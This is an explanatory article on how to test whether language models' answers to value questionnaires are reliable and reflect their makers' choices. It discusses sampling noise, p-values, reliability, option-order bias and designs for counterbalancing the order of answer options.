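# Testing whether language models' answers to value questions are reliable and reflect their designers' choices

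## What it means to test a language model's values against chance

A value questionnaire is a fixed list of questions or statements, called items, that researchers use to estimate how much a person values things like tradition, equality or personal success. Psychologists and political scientists wrote the standard ones for people. In the past few years, researchers have also given them to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, by pasting each item into a prompt and recording the reply. A typical study repeats every item many times, reports that the answers differ significantly from chance, and often concludes that the company behind the model gave it those values. How far the results support that conclusion depends on what the researchers meant by chance, which can be at least four different things here. A test that rules out one of them can fail to rule out the others.

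The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire is widely used to measure values. The current version, which appears in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, has 57 short statements about an imaginary person of the respondent's gender (which has no obvious counterpart for a language model). For example, one statement is "It is important to her to care for nature". Respondents rate how much they are like that person from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Three statements measure each of 19 values. The scorer averages the three ratings and then subtracts the respondent's mean over all the items. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* explains that this keeps someone who picks high numbers throughout from seeming to value everything. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* lists the four groups into which the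 19 values fall as openness to change, self-transcendence, self-enhancement and conservation, which here means security, conformity and tradition.

The World Values Survey is broader. Social scientists have run it in waves since 1981, with questions on religion, family, trust and government, and researchers can compare a model's answers with the survey's national averages. In political tests such as the Political Compass, respondents rate how much they agree with propositions on matters like taxation or punishment. Their ratings determine a position on one or two axes, usually economic left to right and socially liberal to authoritarian.

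These instruments have no answer key, so researchers cannot mark a model right or wrong on, for example, whether tradition matters. They need to compare the result with something else, and chance is often the easiest comparison available.

### How a model comes to give an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), describes how each token is selected. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then either draws a token at random according to those probabilities (sampling) or takes the most likely one (greedy decoding). It adds that token to the text, and the process repeats. When the prompt demands a bare yes or no, a single draw may decide the whole answer.

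Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 55% and "no" 45%. At temperature 1, the draw follows those odds. Lower temperatures produce "yes" more often, although the model's slight leaning hasn't changed: "yes" comes up 60% of the time at 0.5, about 88% at 0.1, and every time at zero.

Even at temperature zero, a model's output can vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which one model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. The texts differed because the load on the server varied. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the sums slightly through rounding. All 1,000 texts were identical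 for the first 102 tokens, however, so a one-word answer would usually be unaffected. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that computing noise hardly changes probabilities near 0 or 1 but matters for those between 0.2 and 0.8, so the questions most likely to be affected are those on which a model is almost evenly split.

Requesting temperature zero may also have no effect. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 96 prompts for one-word answers, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models through a commercial routing service. When he requested temperature zero, 47 of the 105 routes returned answers as varied as before, including those for every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. He infers that those routes ignore the setting. A model whose answers hardly varied in the first place would show the same result, so the count may be somewhat high, but requesting temperature zero clearly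 does not guarantee that it is applied.

### The stages of building one

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a large body of text from books, articles and websites. The resulting base model continues text and has not been trained to act as an assistant, so it may follow a questionnaire item with an answer or with another item.

Next, the developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate example answers written by people or other models. In preference optimisation, they then show it pairs of answers, one marked as better, and adjust it towards the better kind. Many developers add further reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well. When the model is in use, it usually receives a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that precedes the user's first message. A company can use this prompt to tell the assistant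 not to take sides in party politics, without retraining the model.

A value, or something that only resembles one, can enter at any of these points. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, points out that training on human preferences can reward agreement for its own sake. Models have endorsed both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". A high score on an agree/disagree scale may reflect a habit of agreeing and have little to do with what the statements say.

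### Four meanings of chance

Random sampling at a fixed prompt is the most familiar of the four kinds of chance. A run is one administration of a prompt, with no memory of earlier runs, and two runs can differ because the model samples its answers at random. More runs average out this variation, but repetition alone doesn't remove the other three kinds.

Chance can also mean uniform guessing, where a respondent with no leaning picks each option equally often. The researcher then tests whether the model's answers are compatible with that pattern. Language models almost never answer this way, even when nothing is at stake. In Parikh's census, "oak" made up 95% of all answers to "Name a tree", and "hammer" made up 95% of the answers for a tool. Asked to pick any word in the language, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh also tried a more generous null, a respondent who picks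 words in proportion to how common they are in written English. Such a respondent would give the models' favourite answer about 12% of the time on average, but the observed share was 63%. A far from uniform spread of answers to a value item is therefore close to what one should expect of any item, and is little evidence about the model's values.

A model's answer can also depend on how the researcher happened to word the item and order the options, and a different, equally good version might have produced a different answer. Lin's review describes work by Oh and Demberg in which relabelling the two sides of a moral dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences. The form of the reply can matter as much. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), none of eleven models differed significantly from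 people when answering on a five-point scale, but nine did in open-ended answers, mostly by endorsing restrictions more often. Running one version a thousand times would have given a very precise estimate of its result without showing that the other version produced a different one.

Accidents of training are the hardest to detect. A number called the training seed fixes the random elements of training, such as the order of the data. A second training run with the same recipe but a different seed could produce a model that gives somewhat different answers. Repeated questioning cannot reveal this, because every answer comes from the same finished model.

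### One item, twenty runs

For example, a researcher might ask a model in 20 separate runs whether the state should limit inheritance, and get 16 yeses and 4 noes. A statistical test needs a null hypothesis, a precise statement of what "only chance" would look like. Here the null hypothesis is that the answers behave like tosses of a fair coin, so each is yes with probability one half, independently of the others. Twenty tosses can produce 2^20 = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences, of which 6,196 have 16 or more heads and another 6,196 have 16 or more tails. The two-sided binomial test counts both, because the researcher would have been interested in a lopsided result in either direction. The probability of a result at least this lopsided under the null hypothesis is therefore 12,392 divided by 1,048,576, or about 0.012.

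That number is the p-value: the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. In *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (American Statistical Association, 2016), Wasserstein and Lazar warn against the most common misreading, which is to treat the p-value as the probability that chance produced the data. Here, 0.012 describes how badly the answers fit one account of chance, a coin, and has no bearing on accounts that the researcher did not test.

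A confidence interval is more informative than a significance test. It is a range of values calculated by a method that would include the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. If a model answers yes 16 times out of 20, the exact 95% interval for its rate of yes answers is about 56% to 94%, so the model might favor yes only slightly or almost always say yes. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that readers make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests, though many still overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the true value.

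If the same item is run at temperature zero and all 20 answers are yes, p is about 0.000002, some six thousand times smaller than before, because only two of the million possible sequences are that extreme. A model that gives "yes" a probability of only 51% would produce the same result, since greedy decoding always takes the likelier token, so the tiny p-value doesn't show a firm conviction. It only rejects the hypothesis that the answers are fair coin flips, which greedy decoding had already ruled out. The binomial test also assumes independent answers, which repeated answers often are not. Here the nineteen answers after the first are nearly copies of it and add almost nothing about how strongly the model leans. Sampling at temperature 1 would reveal the 51%, given enough runs, and so would reading the token probabilities directly, where the provider exposes them.

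"Enough runs" brings its own difficulty. Imagine a model that answers yes 52% of the time.

| Yes answers | Runs | Two-sided p against a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 100 | about 0.76 |
| 520 | 1,000 | about 0.22 |
| 5,200 | 10,000 | below 0.0001 |

The leaning is the same in every row, and at 10,000 runs its confidence interval is roughly 51% to 53%. Few people would care about a preference of that size. Wasserstein and Lazar point out that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. Cost limits the sample size in studies of human respondents, but another thousand runs of a language model may cost very little. It is better to decide beforehand how precise the estimate should be. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, suggests, for instance, sampling until the 95% interval for a mean score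 is within 0.2 points either way on a five-point scale. A researcher who does that can report how large the leaning is, and whether it is exactly zero then matters much less.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when researchers repeat it with changes that should not matter. Lin's review distinguishes test-retest reliability, which is agreement between repeated administrations of the same questionnaire, parallel-forms reliability, which is agreement between versions with equivalent wording, and internal consistency, which is agreement among items meant to measure the same thing. A model at temperature zero will do very well on test-retest reliability but may fail the other two. Lin adds that the setting with the highest reliability may be the least representative of how people use the model.

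Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users take it to measure. Reliability limits validity because a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 can therefore correlate at most about 0.63 with even a perfect criterion. But high reliability does not guarantee validity. If the training text overrepresents majority opinion, a model may reproduce that opinion every time, and Lin calls such scores "reproducible yet invalid" as evidence of a disposition.

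Researchers can interpret a difference between two groups' means as a difference in values only if the items work the same way in both groups, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that earlier studies of a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire failed to establish this property across countries, which left it doubtful whether the national averages were comparable. Those studies compared only people, and there is even less reason to assume that the items work the same way for people and a language model.

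### A ladder of claims

Lin's workflow is based on the principle that more ambitious claims need more evidence. The claims drawn from value questionnaires can be ranked by ambition, and each requires the study to vary something different.

| Claim | What researchers must sample afresh | Explanation they are trying to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| The answer repeats | Runs of the same prompt | Random sampling |
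| It differs from guessing | Runs, with the options in every order | Uniform guessing |
| It survives rewording | Paraphrases, option orders, answer formats | Accidents of wording and order |
| It predicts behaviour | Tasks in which the model does something | A habit confined to questionnaires |
| It differs between makers | Makers, with several models from each | Ordinary differences between models |
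| A maker's choice caused it | Training runs with and without that choice | Accidents of training and other causes |

The middle column lists the unit of replication, the thing a study must sample anew before its result can generalise over it. Lin's corresponding rule for analysis is that the independent unit is the run in a repeat test, the prompt version in a study of wording, and the model in a comparison of models. Counting every answer as if it came from a separate participant is pseudoreplication, which makes p-values far too small.

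Tests against chance go wrong most easily when they compare companies. Suppose a team collects 1,000 answers from one of company A's models and 1,000 from one of company B's. It has 2,000 answers, but for a claim about the companies it has a sample of only one model from each. The team will almost certainly find a significant difference, but two models from the same company can also differ significantly. Parikh found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, two Anthropic models of the same generation, departed from the other models' usual answers to different degrees (p < 0.001). Asked to name a fruit, Fable answered "mango" in all eight runs. Unless the difference between companies is large compared with such differences within them, the team can't attribute it to the companies. Lin would treat results from fewer than five independent models as essentially descriptive.

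Passing one rung of the ladder does not always require passing those below it. Models from different makers may reliably give different answers that predict no behaviour, and a training experiment can show that a decision changed an answer on one wording only. But success with one unit does not carry over to another. More runs of the same wording cannot show whether an answer holds under a second paraphrase, and more paraphrases cannot show whether it holds in a second training run.

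### What counts as a designer's choice

A designer choice is a decision by the people who built or configured a model that affected its answers, meaning that the answers would have been different if they had decided otherwise and kept everything else the same. The choice is intended if they made it to produce that effect, as when a team writes example answers that decline to endorse a political party. It is implicit if it shaped the model's values without anyone deciding on that effect. For example, a team might license a large set of example answers because they are clear and cheap, and the model might learn the writers' politics from them. The training seed is neither intended nor implicit, because someone entered the number without weighing it and another would have worked just as well.

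The line between intended and unintended slants is not always sharp, because a developer who discovers a slant after release and leaves it in place has, from then on, made a decision about it. We need written guidelines, records of how the team selected its data, or testimony to establish what the developers intended, since a questionnaire given to the model cannot do so.

Causation is easier to study, though the available evidence tends to reflect several changes at once. According to Parikh, two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained base have different favourite answers in 40 of the 96 categories, so something in the later training must be responsible. The company changed several things between the two releases, and the comparison can't show which of them caused the differences.

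The single preference Parikh examines most closely is in OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers published a checkpoint after each training stage. When asked to pick a word, the base model never gave "serendipity" in 199 valid answers. After SFT it was the most frequent answer, with 27 out of 198, and the later stages reduced it to 7% and then 2%. The word occurs in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. In part of that data, a simulated tool returns random words, most often "serendipity" (21 times). Presumably no one at the developer wanted a model with a favourite word, so this would be a small example of an implicit choice. But Parikh did not retrain the model without those examples, and he describes the link to the data as correlational.

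## A Schwartz values questionnaire given many times

If a model gives the same answers in every run, that supports only the most modest claim on the ladder. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) set a harder test in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, a paper for the ICLR 2025 machine-learning conference. They gave six models Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire hundreds of times and checked whether the answers fit together the way people's answers do.

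The researchers tested GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four open models from the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, all now old. In each run, a model received all the statements in one prompt and rated each one. For every model and type of prompt, the researchers collected 300 runs at temperature 0 and 300 at temperature 0.7, half with the male wording of the statements and half with the female. They compared the results with the answers of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

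They used five types of prompt:

- The basic prompt has only the questionnaire's instructions and a request not to explain the ratings.
- The names prompt adds a title and surname for the model to answer as, from a list of 300 combinations spread evenly over five ethnic groups.
- The demographic prompt adds a random age, gender, occupation and hobby.
- For the generated-persona prompt, the model first writes two or three sentences about an imaginary person and then answers as that person.
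- The value-anchor prompt asks for the answers of someone who holds one particular value, in words from a different questionnaire, such as "obeying all rules and laws".

Runs with the basic prompt can differ only because of random sampling and the pronoun in the statements. The other four prompts themselves make the runs differ, which affects what the results can show.

### The order of the values

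To rank the 19 values, Rozen and colleagues subtracted each run's mean from its scores, then averaged each value's score over all runs. They compared this ranking with the human one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Many combinations of model and prompt scored above 0.8. The exception was GPT-4 with the basic prompt, which had a very low correlation.

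In the human data, caring for the people close to you ranks first, at 0.79 points above a person's average rating, and power over others ranks last, at 1.40 points below. GPT-4 with value anchors at temperature zero also put caring near the top and power last, but further apart, at 1.18 points above its average and 2.14 below. It differed more from people on other values, such as protecting nature, which it ranked fourth of the 19 and people rank twelfth, slightly below their average.

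A model that ordered the 19 values at random would almost never reach a rank correlation of 0.8, but hardly anyone expected a random order. Most societies rank care for close others above power, and a model could have learned this ranking from its training text. The rank correlation also doesn't measure how much a model's ratings differ between values. With the names prompt at temperature 0.7, GPT-4 gave six of the 19 values the same average, 0.65 points above its mean. The researchers also lose information about which ratings occurred together when they average over runs.

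### Compatible and opposed values

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values serve similar motives and opposite values conflict. Self-direction, for example, is next to stimulation and opposite conformity. People who identify strongly with someone who wants to form his own views usually identify less with someone who never wants to annoy anyone. Psychologists have found this pattern in hundreds of human samples.

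Rozen and colleagues looked for it in the models by correlating the scores for every pair of values across runs, 171 pairs in all. They then used multidimensional scaling, which places the values on a flat map so that strongly correlated ones lie close together. On a map of human answers, the values form a rough circle in the order that the theory predicts. The researchers rotated and shifted each model's map to fit the human map as closely as possible. They measured the remaining misfit by adding up the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps, so a misfit of zero would mean that the maps were identical.

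This is a stricter test than repetition because a perfectly repeatable model can still fail it. If a model always returns the same 57 numbers, there is no variation to correlate. Under the basic prompt at temperature zero, Gemma 2 27B gave some values an identical score in every run. If the ratings vary at random around fixed averages, the averages will be stable over many runs but the correlations will be close to zero. If a model uses high numbers in some runs and low numbers in others, all the correlations rise together, including those between opposed values. To reproduce the circle, a model has to rate compatible values alike within a run and opposed values differently.

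| Prompt | Misfit to the human map (lowest to highest, over models and temperatures) |
|---|---|
| Basic | 0.42–0.92 |
| Demographic | 0.15–0.75 |
| Names | 0.12–0.71 |
| Generated persona | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.10–0.23 |

To find out why the value anchors fitted so well, Rozen and colleagues aligned the runs so that the anchored value was always at the same point on the circle, then averaged the scores at each point. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours nearly as high, and the values on the opposite side lowest. The scores roughly followed a sine curve in every model except Gemma 2 9B. Each prompt mentioned only one value, so the models must have learned in training which other values tend to go with it. Presenting the items to the Llama models one at a time made little difference to this result.

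The models have learned a fact about people here. The same model will answer as a conformist or a free spirit depending on the anchor, so the good fit is not evidence that the model itself holds either set of values.

The poor fit of the basic prompt is also hard to interpret. Rozen and colleagues conclude that language models cannot be treated as individuals with coherent priorities, partly because models sometimes gave different ratings to items about the same value. Those inconsistent ratings do count against coherence, but the poor fit is weaker evidence. The human circle comes from differences between people, whereas 300 runs of the basic prompt are more like one person filling in the questionnaire 300 times. A person with firm values would give nearly the same answers each time, and we have no reason to expect the small differences to follow the circle.

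Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, measured the same kind of structure without assigning personas. He asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters all 143 questions from the World Values Survey in each conversation, and treated each conversation as a respondent. He correlated the answers to every pair of questions across conversations, and did the same across the survey's human respondents in each country. His self-correlation distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding correlations in two such sets. It ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between two countries' populations, and from about 1.1 to 2.1 between models and people.

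The models whose average answers were closest to people's did not have the most human pattern of correlations between answers. When Mistral 7B reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled its answers, its averages were about as close to the American ones as one Western country's are to another's. But its self-correlation distance was 1.62, because its answers to different questions were much more tightly linked than people's. Llama 3 8B's averages were further from the American ones, but its self-correlation distance was smaller, at 1.29. The links may be so tight because, in a single conversation, every answer becomes part of the prompt for the next question, so a chance answer early on can influence many later ones.

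### Cronbach's alpha when the respondents are runs

Psychologists usually measure the internal consistency of a scale with Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items, the formula is

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

The variances are taken across respondents. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the items' variances and alpha is 0. If respondents who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, the variance of the total is greater than that sum and alpha rises towards 1. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.7.

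With human respondents, a high alpha means that people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others. When every respondent is a run of one model with one prompt, the variances reflect only the randomness of sampling. Suppose a model rates each of three benevolence items 5 in half of its runs and 6 in the other half. Each item then has a variance of 0.25, and the three variances add up to 0.75. If the model draws each rating independently, the total of the three ratings also has a variance of 0.75, and alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 0.75/0.75) = 0. If the three ratings in a run are always the same, the total has a variance of 2.25, and alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 0.75/2.25) = 1. The average rating is 5.5 in both cases, and most people would say that the model rates benevolence highly and steadily in both.

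A model with very stable values can therefore have a low alpha over runs. If it gives identical answers in every run, there is no variance, and the formula divides zero by zero.

A high alpha can be just as misleading. If the researcher assigns a different persona to each run, the runs will differ as the personas do, and alpha will be high because the model can play a role. If all the items are in one prompt, the model may keep its later ratings in line with its earlier ones. Lin warns that very high consistency can be a sign that the model is generating one coherent story instead of responding to each item separately. Lin generally prefers a related coefficient, McDonald's omega, because alpha assumes that all the items reflect the underlying trait equally strongly. But omega is also calculated from differences between respondents, so switching to it doesn't solve the problem.

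Alpha makes more sense when the respondents are different models, since it then shows whether models that score high on one item also score high on the others. For a single model, a more direct check is to ask each of the three items in fresh conversations and compare the items' average ratings.

### How many runs are enough

Lin's rule of sampling until the interval is narrow enough can be turned into a number of runs in advance. If runs are independent and a score has standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval for its mean extends about 1.96 × s / √n either side after n runs. Setting this equal to the desired margin h and solving for n gives

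n = (1.96 × s / h)²

For a standard deviation of 0.8 and a margin of 0.2 points, n is (1.96 × 0.8 / 0.2)² = 7.84² = 61.5, so the researcher needs about 62 runs, and four times as many to halve the margin.

| Standard deviation of the score | Runs for ±0.2 | Runs for ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 62 | 246 |
| 1.2 | 139 | 554 |

Lin recommends estimating the standard deviation from a pilot study with the model itself, because language models usually vary less than people do. Researchers who skip the pilot and apply the rule as they go need to set a minimum number of runs. Otherwise, if the model happened to give the same answer in its first five runs, the estimated standard deviation would be zero and they would stop there. Lin mentions 5 to 100 runs as a typical range, depending on how much the answers vary.

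A margin of 0.2 is small enough to show that a model rates benevolence above power, but too large to put all 19 values in order. In the human data, for example, self-direction in thought and self-direction in action differ by only 0.02 points. Correlations need more runs than means do. The 95% interval around a correlation of zero extends about 0.25 either side with 62 runs, but about 0.11 with the 300 runs that Rozen and colleagues used. The narrower interval makes it much easier to tell compatible values from unrelated ones.

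Libovický's experiments suggest the same conclusion. The average squared difference between a model's answers and a country's mean answers stabilized after about 100 samples. Kullback–Leibler divergence took several hundred, because it compares the whole distribution of answers, including options the model rarely picks. Most of the earlier studies he reviews used between 1 and 10 samples.

Greedy decoding can't replace this repetition because it doesn't estimate a model's average answer. If a model answers 3 with probability 55% and 8 with probability 45%, greedy decoding always returns 3, while the average of sampled answers is 5.25. In Libovický's comparison with American respondents, sampled answers were closer to the human averages than greedy ones in all eight combinations of model and prompt. The largest change was for Mistral 7B with reasoning, where the mean squared difference fell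 from 0.188 to 0.022. The two countries furthest apart in his comparison, Germany and Iran, differed by 0.069. With greedy decoding, the model therefore looked further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians, while with sampling it looked about as close to Americans as another Western country.

These models are small, and larger ones that answer more uniformly may show a smaller gap. But a researcher who wants to know what answers users typically get should sample with the same settings users have.

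### Single answers and averages over many items

Researchers can also average over items. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. They sent each item in a separate request at temperature 1. Some items happened to occur twice, so they could check how consistently the models answered them.

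Three items appeared twice with identical prompts. The 50 models gave 139 pairs of valid answers to these items, and 70.5% of the pairs matched exactly. The first and second answers correlated at .550. Another 35 items appeared in two questionnaires with the same response scale. Plisiecki and colleagues averaged each model's standardised answers to these items separately for each questionnaire, and the two averages correlated at .915 across models.

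One can think of each answer as the sum of a model's general leaning, an effect specific to the item, and random variation. Averaging the answers to 35 items partly cancels the random variation, reducing its standard deviation by a factor of √35, or about six, but preserves the general leaning because it is present in every answer. If the items had nothing in common, averaging would not help, because it would shrink the real differences between models along with the noise.

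The standard formula for this effect, the Spearman–Brown formula, assumes that all the items measure the same thing equally well. The reliability of the average of k items is then kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of a single item. With r = .55 and k = 35, this is about .98. The observed .915 is lower, but it comes from different items than the .55, so one shouldn't expect the formula to predict it.

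There are other reasons not to compare the figures directly. The three items come from anxiety questionnaires with four answer options. If most models nearly always deny a symptom, many of their answers will match even if the rest vary, so 70.5% exact agreement could be less impressive than it sounds. The .550 is calculated from individual answers, and the .915 from 50 model averages. The 35 items are also unusually similar to each other. The researchers had entered one questionnaire about mental imagery and inner speech twice, with 33 items in common, and their reported counts imply that those 33 are among the 35. Items on one theme gain more from averaging than a mixed set would.

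A stable average does not show what the items measure or whether the scores predict behaviour. Plisiecki and colleagues found that a single dimension, which they call the Pinocchio dimension, accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models in their 45 questionnaire scores. It partly reflects how readily a model endorses statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how far it gives socially desirable answers. This interpretation is incomplete. Human judges rated the items on six properties, including these two, and the ratings explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the dimension. Models from the same company could score very differently on it. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all the models.

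One of the 45 questionnaires was a version of Schwartz's, which included the item "I seek out pleasure in life". The variance between models on this item was almost 16 times as large under the neutral prompt as when the researchers asked for a typical human's answer. Models that differ on it may differ mainly in whether they will claim to enjoy anything. If so, a hedonism score could be highly reliable and still reveal little about how much weight a model gives to pleasure.

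### Retesting after several weeks

Runs collected in one afternoon cannot show whether the results will hold next month. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and Lin considers this the greatest threat to reproducing a result, more serious than the computing noise that remains at temperature zero. Lin cites Chen and colleagues, who found substantial differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on several tasks. Researchers should therefore record the exact version and date and, if possible, use a version the provider has promised not to change.

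If answers change after several weeks, an update may be the cause, but sampling and computing noise also change answers. To distinguish an update from noise, a researcher can run each prompt twice on the first day and again later. If 98% of answers agree within the day and only 92% after a month, the extra disagreement suggests that the model or the service has changed.

The largest recent retest is in Lee's working paper *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026). Lee collected 366,120 forced choices from eight models at temperature zero, and about a third of the main responses concerned values. Each prompt named two of ten Schwartz values, a field such as medicine or defence, a level of severity and a time frame. The model wrote its own dilemma to fit these conditions and then chose one of the two values. Lee balanced which value appeared as option A to guard against order effects.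 Four models chose universalism most often, and the other four chose security.

Lee reports repeating a subset of the prompts after three to four weeks and getting the same choice in 91.7% to 98.6% of cases, depending on the model. There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. According to the paper, data collection ran from 16 March to 10 April 2026, but Lee first used two of the eight models on 9 and 10 April, so those two could not have been retested three weeks later within that period. Only one of the eight model names includes a version date, so unannounced updates between tests are hard to rule out. Lee also heads the organisation that runs the benchmark, and it has not released the scenario texts or scoring algorithms that others would need to check the results.

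The same paper compares five scenarios that each model wrote for the same conditions. All five led to the same choice in only 57.4% to 69.2% of cases. Lee adds that at least three of the five always agreed, but this is true of any five choices between two options.

The contrast with the retest is smaller than these percentages suggest, because five answers are less likely to all agree than two. Five choices form ten pairs. If the choices split four to one, six of the ten pairs agree, and if they split three to two, four agree. Lee's figures therefore imply that two scenarios picked at random from a set of five would lead to the same choice 74% to 88% of the time, depending on the model and on how the splits fall. That is still below the retest figures. If Lee's data are sound, giving a model a new story with the same values at stake changed its choice more often than waiting several weeks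 did.

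## Survey answers when the order of the options changes

A new scenario differs from the old one in many ways, so it is hard to tell which of them changed a model's answer. Reversing the options changes only their order, so someone with a firm opinion would give the same answer. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, varied the order for the models of the time and found that most of the models' apparent opinions disappeared.

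### Census questions for 43 models

The researchers used 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey that covers topics such as sex, education, health insurance and income. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and a later version of the paper includes Llama 3. The researchers compared the models' answers with those that about 3.2 million people gave in 2019.

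They read the token probabilities directly, which removes sampling noise, so they did not need repeated runs. Each prompt listed the options as A, B and so on, and ended with "Answer:". The researchers took the probability of each letter as the next token and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. If a model gave A 30% and B 10%, with the other 60% on tokens that were not options, they counted this as 75% for A and 25% for B. These probabilities may not match what a model writes when it can answer freely, and the researchers cite later work by Wang and colleagues that found such mismatches.

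To measure how evenly a model spread its probability over k options, they used normalised entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

H is 1 if all the options are equally likely and 0 if one option has all the probability. A 95–5 split between two options gives about 0.29. In the census data, H varies a lot between questions. Respondents are split almost evenly by sex, for example, but most say no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. For base models, H depended mainly on the size of the model and hardly on the question. Larger models spread their probability more evenly.

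Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that the models were responding to the letters labeling the options, so they used counterbalancing. This means presenting the options in every order equally often, so that each option appears equally often in each position. Nine options have 362,880 possible orders, so the researchers capped the number at 5,000 for long lists, and at 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. The letters stayed in alphabetical order while the options moved. With k options, a model that attends only to content will choose A with probability 1/k on average. The researchers defined A-bias as the difference between the actual probability of A and 1/k.

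All the models had a substantial bias toward option A. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, some of which chose A almost regardless of what it stood for. Models trained to follow instructions were about as biased as base models. Reversing the options for the question about sex could change GPT-2's answers from overrepresenting men to overrepresenting women.

In this experiment A was always first, so the models could have preferred it for either its letter or its position. A further experiment with open base models shuffled letters and positions separately. Both had a statistically significant effect on most questions, but the letter usually mattered more. One possible reason is that many English sentences begin with the word "A". To check this, the researchers replaced the label B with I, which begins even more sentences, and the small models switched to preferring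 I. When the labels were R, S, N and other letters of similar frequency, the letter mattered somewhat less, but the position mattered more.

The researchers then averaged each model's answers over all the orders. For base models of every size, the averages were almost perfectly even across the options on every question. Instruction-tuned models' averages were less even but generally no closer to the census. GPT-4 matched people most closely, but its averages were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

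This changes how one should read claims that a model represents a particular group. If one group splits 55–45 on a question and another splits 90–10, a model that always splits 50–50 will look more like the first group, even if it has learned nothing about either. Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models were closest to the opinions of moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with lower incomes, and that models represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that in the same polls, the groups closest to the base models gave the most even answers in their demographic categories, and the poorly represented groups gave the least even.

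An even split may be a reasonable answer to the census questions, because a language model has no sex or health insurance. That reason does not apply to the opinion polls, but the models' answers to those were also closer to an even split than to the answers of any group. The polls included some 1,500 questions for American groups and 2,300 for national populations. The researchers left OpenAI's models out of this test because of the cost.

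### An always-A model and Fisher's exact test

A model might always answer A when asked to choose between being candid with a colleague and sparing the colleague's feelings. If candour is option A in all 40 runs, the model chooses candour 40 times. The probability of a result this lopsided from a fair coin is about two in a trillion, so the researcher may conclude that the model firmly values candour. If candour is option A in only half the runs, the model chooses it 20 times. This even average does not mean that the model is guessing, since it still answers A every time.

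A more careful researcher does 40 runs in each order. The model now chooses candour 40 times out of 80. The binomial test gives p = 1, and the 95% interval for its rate of candid answers is about 39% to 61%. The model looks neutral, although it never weighed the two options. Counterbalancing has corrected the average, but the average doesn't show why the model chose each option equally often.

The researcher can find the error by not adding the two orders together:

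| Order | Chose candour | Chose kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Candour is A | 40 | 0 |
| Kindness is A | 0 | 40 |

Fisher's exact test applies to tables like this one. Its null hypothesis is that the order does not affect which option the model chooses. With the row and column totals fixed, the test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the answers between the rows at least this unevenly.

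With four runs in each order, for example, the always-A model chooses candour in four of the eight runs. If the order makes no difference, those four answers are equally likely to fall on any of the 70 possible sets of four runs. Two of these sets put all the candid answers in the same order, so p = 2/70, or about 0.03. With 40 runs in each order, there are about 10^23 possible sets, and p is about 2 × 10^−23.

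Here are four imaginary models, each with 40 runs in each order:

| Model | Chose candour when it was A | Chose candour when it was B | Total | Fisher's p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 40 | 0 | 40 of 80 | 2 × 10^−23 |
| Always prefers candour | 40 | 40 | 80 of 80 | 1 |
| Has no preference | 20 | 20 | 40 of 80 | 1 |
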